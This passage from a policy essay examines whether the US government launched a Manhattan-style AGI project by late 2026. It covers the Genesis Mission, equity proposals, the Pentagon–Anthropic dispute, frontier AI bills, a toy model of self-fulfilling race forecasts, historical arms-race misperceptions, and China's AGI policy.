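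Congress's most direct response to the prospect of AGI was to order a study. The annual defence act became law on 18 December 2025, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025). Section 1535 gave the defence secretary until 1 April 2026 to set up a committee on future AI. The deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it, according to DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025). The members must examine which technologies might produce AGI, what resources the military would need, and how commanders could override such systems. They must also assess whether America's adversaries are pursuing AGI, which the commission had largely taken for granted.

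The committee's findings are due by 31 January 2027, more than two years after the commission called for a race in November 2024. A project could still follow this slow start. Roosevelt also began with a small committee, and he approved full-scale plants about 40 months after Einstein wrote to him. Forty months from the commission's call would be March 2028, within the period Aschenbrenner predicted. But Congress often orders a study when it does not want to decide, so the committee's existence is weak evidence for either outcome.

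Other parts of the same act changed how the military deals with AI companies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, one section requires common standards for testing and buying models. Another creates a task force on isolated computing environments where the Defense Department can experiment with AI and train its own models. Lawfare notes the National Security Agency must also write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft by foreign states. Aschenbrenner thought adequate security would require a government project, but this measure offers companies help with security and leaves them in charge of training.

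### "Manhattan Project 2"

The Trump administration began applying the Manhattan Project name to AI soon after taking office. On 28 February 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright visited Oak Ridge, where the original project enriched uranium, and called for a "Manhattan Project 2" in AI, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Energy Secretary focuses on American leadership during ORNL visit*. In a written statement that day, he said, "We're at the start of a new Manhattan Project." Later in 2025, The Hill's *Trump Energy secretary* quoted him as writing, "The AI race is the second Manhattan project".

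Wright first called for a Manhattan Project, then announced that one was beginning, and finally used the term for an undirected race among companies and countries.

The 2025 AI event at Oak Ridge was modest. The Department of Energy's *Secretary Wright Leads AI Collaboration Event from Oak Ridge National Lab* (2025) describes a one-day session that OpenAI hosted with nine national laboratories. More than 1,000 scientists tried out frontier models on research problems, judged the answers and helped to improve future systems. The event gave officials no say over how models were trained. Government scientists were helping companies improve products that the companies would keep, whereas companies at Oak Ridge in the 1940s had worked on a product for the Army.

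### The Genesis Mission

The programme that most resembles a Manhattan Project on paper is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), calls for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The Energy Department leads the mission, and both the department and its laboratories grew out of the bomb programme, which is why Malmgren could call AI "Trump's Manhattan Project".

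The order establishes the Genesis Mission to speed up "the application of AI for transformative scientific discovery" and does not mention AGI. It requires the energy secretary to build a computing platform that connects the national laboratories' supercomputers, robotic laboratories and scientific data. Researchers will use the platform to train models for particular fields and to run AI agents that test hypotheses and automate experiments. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the overall aim is to double scientific productivity within a decade.

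The first projects fit that description. In July 2026 the department selected 278 projects. Universities lead 168 of them, government laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofit organisations 4. The largest is a three-year, $60 million effort to build and run nuclear plants faster and more cheaply. In October the department added 12 larger awards worth $159 million, for work such as simulating a fusion device, designing enzymes and extracting rare-earth elements. By its first anniversary, the mission had 297 projects at 369 institutions.

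The Department of Energy's change of vocabulary makes these projects sound more like a race to AGI than they are. In July the department described its tools as AI. By October, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) was calling them "Super Intelligence (SI)". The department's anniversary fact sheet, *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026), describes a new machine at Oak Ridge called Lux as an "SI supercomputer". The work is still applied science, such as simulating up to a billion scenarios for the electricity grid in a day. Anyone who settles a forecasting question by searching for a federal "superintelligence" programme could easily count the Genesis Mission by mistake.

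The funding is also small compared with the Manhattan Project's. *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that the White House asked for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office in the 2027 fiscal year, and both chambers of Congress rejected the request. A Senate draft from November would allow about $468 million for Genesis work across three of the department's offices. In early December, a stopgap law that expires on 11 December was still funding the department at the previous year's levels.

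| Sum | Amount | Compared with one year at the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP ($122 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Senate draft for Genesis work | $0.468 billion | 0.4% |
| White House request for the AI and quantum office | $1.2 billion | 1% |
| Commitments from industry | $2.5 billion | 2% |
| Commitments from federal agencies | More than $5 billion | 4% |

The agencies' and companies' commitments together equal only about 6% of the Manhattan benchmark, and they may cover several years. The Senate's figure is less than Amazon's planned average daily capital spending for 2026. Darío Gil, the under secretary who runs the mission, told Wilkinson that "we're limited" by funding and that the mission would take a decade. He also disputed reports that his office was diverting money from other research. In 1944, by contrast, congressional leaders arranged almost unlimited funds for the War Department,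 and most members of Congress did not know the money was for a bomb.

The companies' $2.5 billion consists of computing time, access to models, usage credits and similar help, rather than cash for a government laboratory to spend. The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) promises researchers "advanced AI models and software made available through industry partners". The mission therefore depends on the companies for its most capable general models, and the companies decide when to train them.

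When a national laboratory trains a model of proteins or plasma on its own supercomputer, the government controls the training and owns the result. It therefore has both powers in Anderson-Samways and Delaney's test, but over a specialized model rather than a general one. The order leaves some room for this to change, since it requires the platform to support "large-scale model training". A future administration could use the platform to train a general system, but it would need far more money than Congress has been willing to provide.

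### Proposals for public ownership

In 2026 the discussion turned from the government funding AI to the government owning part of it. On 5 June, Trump said the government might take shares in leading AI companies, naming OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). One proposal was a "Public Wealth Fund" to which OpenAI would donate stock. In early July, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) cited a Financial Times report that Sam Altman was suggesting each leading company give the government 5% of its equity.

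Anthropic did not join in. The June reports that prompted Thierer's essay had described early talks between officials and both companies, but a few weeks later PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported that Anthropic had held no such talks. The White House published no details over the summer. On 1 October, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) quoted the president's latest known position, from an interview with TIME: "I might. Maybe I could do that". No deal with either company was publicly known by early December.

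At the higher of Anthropic's two reported valuations, a 5% stake would be worth about $88 billion, nearly ten times what the government put into Intel. It would give little control, because the other shareholders could outvote the government on everything.

The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) describes Senator Bernie Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would require certain AI companies to transfer half of their equity to a public fund. A seven-member commission would oversee the fund, which would pay the public directly as it grew. The government would also get voting rights and seats on the companies' boards.

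If all shares carried equal votes, a half share would let the commission block any decision that needs shareholders' approval, but not force one through alone. Its board seats might give it real influence over training. The government would still not own a model under the bill, because shareholders do not own a company's property. Sanders's main purpose is to share the profits, so even his version of public ownership is not designed as an AGI project. The Congressional Research Service says companies or their shareholders might challenge the transfer in court.

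Officials could get more control with a much smaller holding, like the government's "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which gives it special rights over some of the company's decisions. A similar share in an AI company, with a veto over training runs, would give the government part of the control the test requires. But nobody in the White House is publicly known to have proposed one.

Schneier and his co-author proposed nationalising OpenAI and Anthropic only if investors turned away from the companies. That has not happened, and in November 2026 investors put $81 billion into Anthropic.

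### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The administration has been much more coercive in a dispute over how the military may use Anthropic's model Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that Claude would not be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions. The government then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws, which shut the company out of defence work.

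The courts have disagreed about these designations. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. According to HSF Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November.

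The dispute supports part of Aschenbrenner's argument. He predicted that officials would not let a private company control a technology of great military importance, and the Pentagon did object to a company limiting what soldiers could do with its model. Every developer can influence its own models, so an official who took the majority's reasoning seriously might go further and conclude that the military needs its own copy of a model and control over how it is trained.

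He expected Washington to bring the leading laboratories together, but it pushed one of them away. The designation did not give officials a copy of Claude or let them stop a training run. Anthropic lost a contract worth up to $200 million, kept its restrictions and became a public company worth more than a trillion dollars. Threatening to withhold government business is unlikely to make a company of that size hand over control of its research.

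The ruling might matter more for companies that are weaker or more dependent on federal contracts. If the courts let officials exclude a supplier for refusing their terms, the next company has more reason to accept such terms, and a future contract could include government control of training. Procurement could in this way lead to a government-led project. But the government's public demands in this case concerned how the military could use a finished model.

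### The frontier AI bills

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, but none had become law. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of powerful models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

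Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes further. It would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which would turn the voluntary testing of 2026 into something like a licence. A company could still train any model and use it internally without approval. That matters a great deal if the first important use of advanced AI is to speed up the company's own research.

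The SAFE AI Act would come closest to giving the government control over training. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to others. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Officials with that power could slow or stop a training run but could not order a company to begin one or deliver the model. The proposal is only a discussion draft with one Republican backer.

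All three bills will have to be reintroduced if they do not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed, so even if the new Congress passed it that January, they would not apply until July 2028. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to have overtaken the best human AI researchers by then.

### Whether any programme meets the definition

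The table applies the two parts of Anderson-Samways and Delaney's test to each event.

| Event | Does the government decide when training starts and stops? | Does it acquire the model? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission's AGI recommendation | Not specified | Yes, if the project succeeded | Congress has not adopted it |
| Pentagon committee on future AI | No | No | Report due 31 January 2027 |
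| "Manhattan Project 2" | No | No | A slogan |
| Genesis Mission | Only for its own scientific models | Only its own scientific models | Running, with 2027 funding unsettled |
| 5% equity stakes | No | No | No known deal |
| Sanders's 50% fund | Possibly some influence, through votes and board seats | No | Not law |
| Supply-chain designation | No | No | One upheld, rehearing requested |
| FRONTIER Act | No | No | Not law |
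| MONITOR Act | No, it covers release | No | Not law |
| SAFE AI Act | Could slow or stop it, but not start it | No | Discussion draft |

No row has a "yes" in both columns for a general AI system. The commission's plan might have had a "yes" in both, depending on the contracts, but Congress never funded it.

A Manhattan Project for AGI would have to meet a higher standard, and the Genesis Mission is the only candidate. The government started and directs it, and Trump described it as urgent, but it is small compared with the original Manhattan Project and its purpose is not to build AGI. It has only the first of Berg and Ho's three features, government initiation. It has not consolidated the companies' computing power, and its spending is a small fraction of Berg and Ho's benchmark.

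A secret project is possible, since most of Congress did not know about the original Manhattan Project. But a programme on the same scale today would be hard to hide, because it would need more than $100 billion a year and a substantial share of the country's AI chips, and investors and analysts follow the market for those chips closely. A classified contract that gave officials control over one company's training run would be much easier to hide. The public record is therefore strong evidence against a Manhattan-scale project, and somewhat weaker evidence against any government-led project.

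### Aschenbrenner's dates so far

Most of Aschenbrenner's dated predictions are not yet due.

| Prediction | Date he gave | Score in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratories leak key AGI breakthroughs to China | By June 2026 | Cannot be scored from public evidence |
| The mood in Washington turns sombre, and officials ask whether they need an AGI Manhattan Project | Around 2026 or 2027 | Partly right |
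| Some form of government AGI project is under way | Late 2026 to 2028 | None publicly known, with about two years left |
| Models can do an AI researcher's work | By 2027 ("strikingly plausible") | Still open and looking stronger |
| An intelligence explosion begins | 2028 or 2029 | Not yet due |
| Superintelligence exists | By 2030 | Not yet due |

His prediction about Washington's mood was only partly right, though it held up better than a sceptic might have expected in 2024. The commission raised the question of a Manhattan Project early, in its report. By the summer of 2026, officials were restricting foreign access to Anthropic's best models, and the president was talking about owning shares in the laboratories. But the people with the power to start a project mostly debated testing, access and ownership instead.

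The lack of a project so far counts only slightly against him. Someone who gave a 60% chance of a project starting between October 2026 and December 2028, spread evenly over those 27 months, should lower that estimate only to about 58% after two months without one.

The budget is stronger evidence against Aschenbrenner's forecast. He expected Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, but Congress rejected a request for $1.2 billion. The leading laboratories have not merged, and no core team of their researchers is known to have moved to a secure government site. He gave no separate dates for these steps, so they could still happen, but a government preparing for them would probably have started by funding its existing AI programme.

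Aschenbrenner's comparison with Covid, when Congress acted within weeks, has also held up poorly. White House officials were briefing AI executives about their plans by early May 2026, and seven months later Congress had passed none of the frontier AI bills. He could reply that Claude Mythos was too small a shock and that the real one is still to come. That may be true, but if every weak response can be explained this way, this part of his forecast cannot be proved wrong before the end of 2028.

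### Evidence for gradual control and for private leadership

The best evidence that government control is growing gradually comes from measures that companies could not ignore. The order that led Anthropic to take two models offline in June affected its customers around the world. The appeals court's ruling lets the Pentagon keep punishing a company for its terms of use. The defence act's standards will apply to anyone who wants to sell AI to the military. All three frontier bills would let the government block dangerous models, which suggests that at least some lawmakers now consider that power a minimum. If Congress passed something like the MONITOR Act together with the SAFE AI Act's system of evaluators, the government would have binding authority over releases and could monitor training closely, while private investors still owned the companies.

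Other measures, such as a committee that writes a report and a possible share purchase by the president, are less informative because they have not yet changed who controls anything.

The main argument for continued private leadership is that companies train the models and private investors fund them. The government's flagship AI programme gets its best general models from companies. Congress has declined to give that programme even 1% of the annual cost of a Manhattan-sized project, while Anthropic raised $81 billion from investors in a single offering. Anthropic has also stayed at the front of the field despite a long conflict with the Pentagon.

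These two sets of evidence are compatible because they concern different stages of the work. Companies have kept control of training, while the government has gained some power over who can use the finished models. Companies could therefore stay in the lead for years while the government tightens its control over releases. A binding federal decision about a particular training run would be the first clear break with this pattern. The Pentagon committee's report in January could move the government towards such a decision if it recommends that the military pay for its own frontier model.

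## Whether calling a project inevitable makes it more likely

Some writers think a government AGI project is a choice, and that confidently predicting one can help bring it about. Most of the arguments so far treat the forecast as separate from the event. Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026) draws a lesson from the original Manhattan Project, that scientists have considerable influence over such work and a corresponding moral responsibility. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* warns that the story of a race with China could become a "self-fulfilling prophecy".

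### How a prediction could cause a project

Calling an American project inevitable could make it more likely by prompting a rival government to act. If Chinese officials read that the project is certain, they might start their own to avoid falling behind, and Washington might then start one in response. Anderson-Samways and Delaney warn in *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* that overconfident claims could lead other countries to launch projects.

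A rival could also react without starting an AGI project of its own. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argue in a paper quoted by Fortune (2025) that an American bid for dominance would risk "hostile countermeasures". If these included sabotage, an American laboratory that had suffered it might ask the government for protection, and Aschenbrenner considers security reason enough for a government project.

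Officials could also take the prediction for granted and debate only how to run a project, not whether to have one. The Special Competitive Studies Project's *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2025) is a memo to the president from a think tank associated with Schmidt. Its subject line assumes the United States is in an AGI competition with China, and it recommends "moonshot" programmes modelled on the Manhattan Project.

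Finally, researchers and funders who think a project is certain might stop working on alternatives, such as a treaty or better regulation of private companies. Researchers who would otherwise refuse to join the project might join because they think it will go ahead without them. There is some evidence that people plan around the prediction. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) reports 12 months of work on how a national project could succeed or fail, including interviews with more than 100 specialists. But nobody has shown that such work displaces work on alternatives, and there is at least one counterexample. Several of the people who predicted a race in *AI 2027* later designed an international deal in *AI 2040*.

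### A toy model

The following model uses invented numbers to illustrate how beliefs about a rival could feed on themselves. Suppose that the United States and China each decide whether to launch a project according to the same rule:

chance of launching = 0.1 + 0.6 × (belief that the other will launch)

The 0.1 stands for a country's own reasons to launch, such as hopes of economic growth or lobbying by contractors. The 0.6 is how strongly the country reacts to its rival. Its chance of launching is 10% if it is sure its rival will not launch and 70% if it is sure its rival will.

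The situation is stable when each country's belief about the other is accurate. If *p* is each country's chance of launching, then *p* = 0.1 + 0.6*p*, so 0.4*p* = 0.1 and *p* is 25%. Fear of the rival accounts for 15 of the 25 percentage points.

Now suppose that many confident essays convince both governments that the other has a 90% chance of launching. Each country's real chance rises to 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9, or 64%. The false belief has raised the real chance, but not to 90%. If each government's intelligence service discovers the real figure, both will lower their beliefs to 64%, which lowers the real chance to 48%. Further corrections lower it to 39%, 33% and 30%, and it keeps approaching 25%, with each correction closing 40% of the remaining gap. The effect of a false belief therefore fades if the belief changes nothing else, and it would end immediately if both governments learned the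 stable figure of 25% at once.

A prediction has a lasting effect if it changes the rule. Suppose the essays lead each country to create an AGI office with a budget, staff and contractors who lobby for more money, and this raises the figure for each country's own motives from 0.1 to 0.2. The stable chance of a launch then doubles from 25% to 50% (0.2 divided by 0.4). It rises by more than 10 percentage points because each country also reacts to the increase in the other. If only the American figure rises to 0.2, the stable values are about 41% for the United States and 34% for China, even though China's own motives haven't changed.

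A false belief could also do permanent damage if a government acts on it before anyone corrects it. The chance of launching in the first round is 64%, so at least one country may well have a project by the time the intelligence arrives, and large projects are hard to cancel.

The results depend heavily on the 0.6. If governments ignored each other, it would be 0, and predictions about a rival would make no difference. It could be negative if a country that expected to lose a race preferred to negotiate. The model therefore shows only what follows if governments react to each other this way.

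### The German bomb and the missile gap

In 2022, Haydn Belfield, a researcher on catastrophic risks, described two historical cases in which American experts pushed for a crash programme because they believed they were in a race. In both cases, the rival was not racing. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022) covers the same cases.

| | The German bomb | The missile gap |
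|---|---|---|
| What American experts believed | Germany might build an atomic bomb first | The Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles |
| What was true | Hitler decided against a crash programme in June 1942 | The Soviet Union had four such missiles in 1961, against about 40 American ones |
| When they learned the truth | Late 1944, for at least one scientist at Los Alamos | June 1961, in a secret intelligence estimate |
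| What the United States did next | Finished the bomb and used it on Japan | Kept building missiles |

The fear of a German bomb was reasonable at first. German scientists had been the first to split a heavy atom, and nobody in the United States could be sure what they had done since. But Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, and the physicists on the German programme thought a bomb would take three to four years, too long to affect the war. Germany also needed the materials and workers for other weapons. Hitler decided against pursuing a bomb two months before the US Army set up the Manhattan Engineer District, so almost all of the American spending came after Germany had left the race.

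Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, resigned after learning in late 1944 that there was no German programme to deter. According to Belfield, he was the only scientist to do so. In the toy model's terms, the fear of Germany had by then changed the rule. The United States had built the plants, hired the staff and found another enemy to use the bomb against, so correcting the belief about Germany was no longer enough to stop the work.

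Fear of a missile gap began in 1957, when the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched the first satellite, Sputnik. That November an official study, the Gaither Report, warned that the United States was falling behind. The Air Force and the CIA thought the Soviets might have several hundred missiles as early as 1959, enough to destroy most American bombers on the ground. The Army and Navy disagreed but had little influence. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the overestimate by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages".

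Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear strategy at RAND in those years, later published the 1961 estimate's figure of four missiles. He pointed out that the Soviets could have built many more in the three years since their first test, so they had evidently chosen not to. The government classified the estimate above "top secret", so many people who had argued from a missile gap could not find out they were wrong.

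Belfield thinks the fear of Germany may have brought the atomic bomb forward by about a decade, and that the false estimate of a missile gap brought the mass deployment of long-range missiles forward by about five years. These are guesses about what would have happened otherwise. The war with Japan might have been reason enough for a bomb programme, and Sputnik might have led to a large missile force even without the false estimate.

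The cases are good evidence that a government can start or speed up a huge programme because of a false belief about a rival, but weaker evidence that a prediction makes itself true. Germany never built the bomb that Americans feared. The Soviet Union did build one, and tested it in 1949 with the help of secrets its spies stole from the Manhattan Project, but nobody in 1942 was trying to beat the Soviets. Aschenbrenner is also predicting what his own government will do, whereas the scientists of the 1940s and the analysts of the 1950s were mistaken about a foreign one.

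Belfield also selected cases in which the fear was wrong, though he mentions errors in the other direction, such as the American estimate that the Soviets would need a decade to build a bomb, when they needed four years. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists accepts that the scientists were right to push for a crash programme in 1942, given how little they knew. It advises finding out whether a rival is really racing, and a government that did so could in principle discover that the rival is. Finding out may be harder with AI, because a country can fake progress in software more easily than it can fake a missile.

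### How the race became a premise in Washington

People have made false claims about a Chinese AGI project too. *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026) summarises a New Yorker report that Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. When asked for his source, he said "I've heard things", according to Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction*. Intelligence agencies found no evidence of the programme, and one official concluded that Altman was using it as a sales pitch. The false belief faded because the agencies checked it, and OpenAI did not get the money.

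The broader claim that the United States and China are in an AI race has been much more successful. Transformer traces it to 2017, when China announced that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. American technology companies used the claim to argue against regulation, and defence companies to seek contracts. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". In 2021 a national commission chaired by Schmidt warned that the country was unprepared for Chinese competition. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million that year to $1.8 billion in 2024.

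But officials who accept that there is a race do not necessarily conclude that the government should build AGI. The Biden administration used the race to justify export controls on chips. The Trump administration used it to justify removing rules and selling American technology abroad, and its AI adviser Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". Both administrations treated the race as a reason to help American companies at least as much as a reason to take control of them. For talk of a race to lead to a government project, officials would probably also have to believe that AGI is near and that companies cannot handle it.

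That combination is Aschenbrenner's argument. A commenter on *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI* thought his essays had contributed to the congressional commission's recommendation, since many important people had read them, but added that the background work had begun before he was involved. The essays may therefore have made the recommendation more likely without being its main cause. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus blames a wider group, arguing in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that people who warned of imminent AGI made officials like Hegseth more eager to have it. This could well be true, but Hegseth's department was also using Claude, and officials who use a powerful model can see that it might be valuable without reading an essay about it.

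The name "Manhattan Project" may have an effect of its own. Gibbons observes that the comparison with nuclear weapons has become the dominant one out of more than fifty for AI, and now appears throughout government speeches, policy debates and the news. She says analysts have neglected the Manhattan Project framing, among other aspects of the comparison. She finds the nuclear analogy useful in one way, which is that it draws attention to the danger of giving one person enormous responsibility. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that could eventually harm millions of people.

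But she also points out that a nuclear weapon does its damage when a leader uses it, while most of the harm from a released model would come later, from strangers who use it to attack computer systems or develop biological weapons. Building the model first would not remove that danger. Gibbons wants to give the government "space and time" to deal with the threats from advanced AI, whereas the Manhattan Project is a template for going as fast as possible.

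The historian Adam Tooze makes a related criticism in a column that Caixin published as *不，人工智能竞赛不是当代的“曼哈顿计划”* (2026) ("No, the AI race is not today's Manhattan Project"). He thinks the White House compares the Genesis Mission to the bomb programme because it sounds urgent and dramatic but also reassuring. He considers the picture sanitised, because today's AI came out of private companies and the commercial logic behind search engines and advertising. Readers who accept the comparison may assume that the government is already in charge.

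### Whether China has a state AGI project

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner wrote that the Chinese Communist Party would likely have launched a "formidable AGI effort" by 2026 or 2027. As of early December 2026, public evidence does not show an effort on the scale he had in mind, although the Chinese state supports AGI research.

The most important official document, the five-year plan that China adopted in March 2026, says the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* identifies this as the first explicit reference to AGI in a major Chinese national policy document. It adds that the cautious verb "explore" suggests Beijing is not convinced that building ever larger models is the only route to AGI.

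People disagree about how much the mention of AGI in China's five-year plan means. The post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* notes that it takes up less than half a sentence in a 140-page document. One commenter argued that the Chinese term is closer to "general-purpose artificial intelligence" and need not mean AI that outperforms people at everything. Another pointed out that the goals in a five-year plan usually affect which provincial leaders get promoted, so even a short phrase can direct money and effort. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* reads the brevity as a sign that Beijing is still more interested in near-term applications. Caixin Global's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) calls the plan's whole tone on AI "remarkably subdued".

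China's main AI policy, the AI+ initiative of August 2025, is meant to spread the technology through the economy. Transformer reports that it does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The Jamestown Foundation (2025), an American think tank, argues that AI+ turned "AGI-linked targets" into national benchmarks, that Beijing and several provinces had been writing AGI into local plans since 2020, and that China's leaders see advanced research and everyday applications as reinforcing each other. The two readings are partly compatible, because a government can pay for AGI research and expect it to help factories and hospitals without staking the nation's future on building AGI first.

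*Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) found that China's top state-funded institutes were looking for alternative routes to AGI, including AI that learns by acting in the physical world. CSET's *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (October 2025) noted that Alibaba had publicly embraced AGI and superintelligence, which undermines the common claim that China cares only about applications.

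China's AGI efforts lack the concentration that made the Manhattan Project a single effort. According to Transformer, the Chinese government has made no concerted move to centralise the country's computing power, as it would need to do for a state project to train AGI. Funding is also much smaller. Zhipu AI, one of the Chinese companies that say they are pursuing AGI, had raised around $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. A secret project might not appear in published plans, but gathering a large share of China's scarce advanced chips would be hard to hide from the companies that lost them.

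China has not visibly started a Manhattan Project for AGI, but it could start one quickly. CGTN (2025), a Chinese state broadcaster, describes a policy of using the "national system" to mobilise resources for AI, although the policy puts applications first. A government that can already direct companies and data in this way would need less preparation than Washington to start a project.

### How China has read American statements

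The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) argues that American companies are racing to AGI while China pursues long-term development. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a stronger claim, that the idea of a race for global dominance began as a fiction and that almost nobody outside the West promotes it. That claim is overstated if the Jamestown Foundation is right that Beijing has its own AGI targets.

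There is some direct evidence that American statements affect the debate in China. The White House declared a race for "global dominance" in the opening line of the AI plan it published in July 2025. Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai at the time, where a Chinese participant remarked that the line made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is one remark at one meeting, but it shows how an American claim about a race could weaken the people in China who most want to avoid one.

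The evidence does not show that calling an American project inevitable is causing a Chinese AGI project. The American commission publicly called for a race to AGI in November 2024, and 16 months later only half a sentence of China's five-year plan was about AGI. If Beijing reacted strongly to such calls, the plan would have been a natural place for that reaction to appear. Chinese leaders may have noticed that Congress never funded the proposal, and they might react quite differently to an American project with money, chips and a director. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) concludes that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, but might feel compelled to if the idea of a race took hold.

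### Objections to the self-fulfilling view

Governments may respond far more to what AI can do than to what people write about it. The events of 2026 mostly support this objection. The commission's recommendation produced no programme, while the hacking ability of Claude Mythos led to White House briefings and an executive order within months. If capabilities drive decisions, then in the toy model they raise the 0.1 in both countries regardless of predictions, and essayists bear little responsibility for the result. Tallarita (2026) goes further in *Why would anyone build it?*, finding that the atomic scientists' reasons for continuing sound very much like those of today's AI developers. He considers it extremely likely that somebody will build superintelligence if it is possible. His claim is about the technology, though, and companies could build it without a government project.

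The objection is also incomplete, because officials have to interpret what they see. They could have taken Mythos as a reason to merge the laboratories, regulate them or spend more on computer security. Officials who had read for two years that a Manhattan Project was coming might have been quicker to think of a merger. So far they have chosen testing and access instead, which suggests that the idea has had limited influence on them.

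Another objection is that silence would prevent preparation. If a project is a serious possibility, somebody needs to work out beforehand how to secure it, who should oversee it and what could go wrong. *America's Superintelligence Project* could not have examined how a project might fail without discussing it openly. Public predictions also alert opponents, who can help to prevent a project if they resist it strongly enough. Reports of talks about equity stakes prompted Thierer's essay in a similar way.

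This is a good argument for discussing a project but not for calling it inevitable. Planners can prepare for something that has only a 30% chance of happening. Anderson-Samways and Delaney recommend preparing for both government-led and private development, which makes little sense to someone certain of either. Opponents also have less reason to organise against a project they believe they cannot stop.

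Suppose, in the toy model, that both governments believe whatever forecasters tell them about each other. If forecasters say that a launch is certain, each country's real chance of launching rises to 70%. If they say 34%, the workshop's figure for a somewhat different question, the real chance is about 30%. Only a forecast of 25% is accurate once both governments believe it. A forecast of certainty is therefore wrong even when both governments believe it, and it raises the chance of a race more than a forecast of 25% or 34% does.

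Forecasters can also make clear that they are not recommending what they predict, as the *AI 2027* team did. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) distinguishes them from the companies and politicians who advocate a race. A Chinese official deciding how to respond might not care about that distinction, since a race would be just as threatening whether or not Americans wanted it. The distinction matters more to American readers, who can treat an unwelcome forecast as a reason to change course.

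## Whether a national race to AGI would raise the risk of catastrophe

Aschenbrenner wants the United States to build superintelligence first because he thinks whoever has it will dominate everyone else. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept this premise for the sake of argument and conclude that racing would be self-defeating. They argue that if superintelligence is powerful enough to be worth racing for, the race could start a war, produce an AI that nobody can control, or give a few people control of the United States.

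### Why the prize makes the race dangerous

The case for racing depends on superintelligence giving the first country to have it a decisive military advantage. Military power would have to jump suddenly, since rivals could match a gradual improvement or interrupt it. Superintelligence would also have to overcome nuclear deterrence, because China can now deter a stronger America by threatening to destroy a single large city. Governments would also have to understand all this and put their own survival first, or they would have no reason to race.

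If China's leaders fit this description and learned that an American project was close to success, they would have to act before it succeeded, because afterwards their nuclear weapons would no longer protect them. A full nuclear attack would be suicidal, but they might think they could contain a smaller war fought with cyberattacks, conventional strikes on datacentres and chip factories, or even tactical nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about a race to superintelligence in which the countries that were behind regularly ended up fighting.

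Better security does not solve this problem. If China can steal the project's research, it can keep up using work the United States paid for, and if it cannot, it has more reason to attack. The United States could escape the danger if China did not realise what superintelligence meant, but in that case China would not be racing. The United States could try to hide its progress, but the datacentres, the electricity use and the movements of researchers would probably reveal it. China might also choose not to attack because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that neither side would have time to spare for safety.

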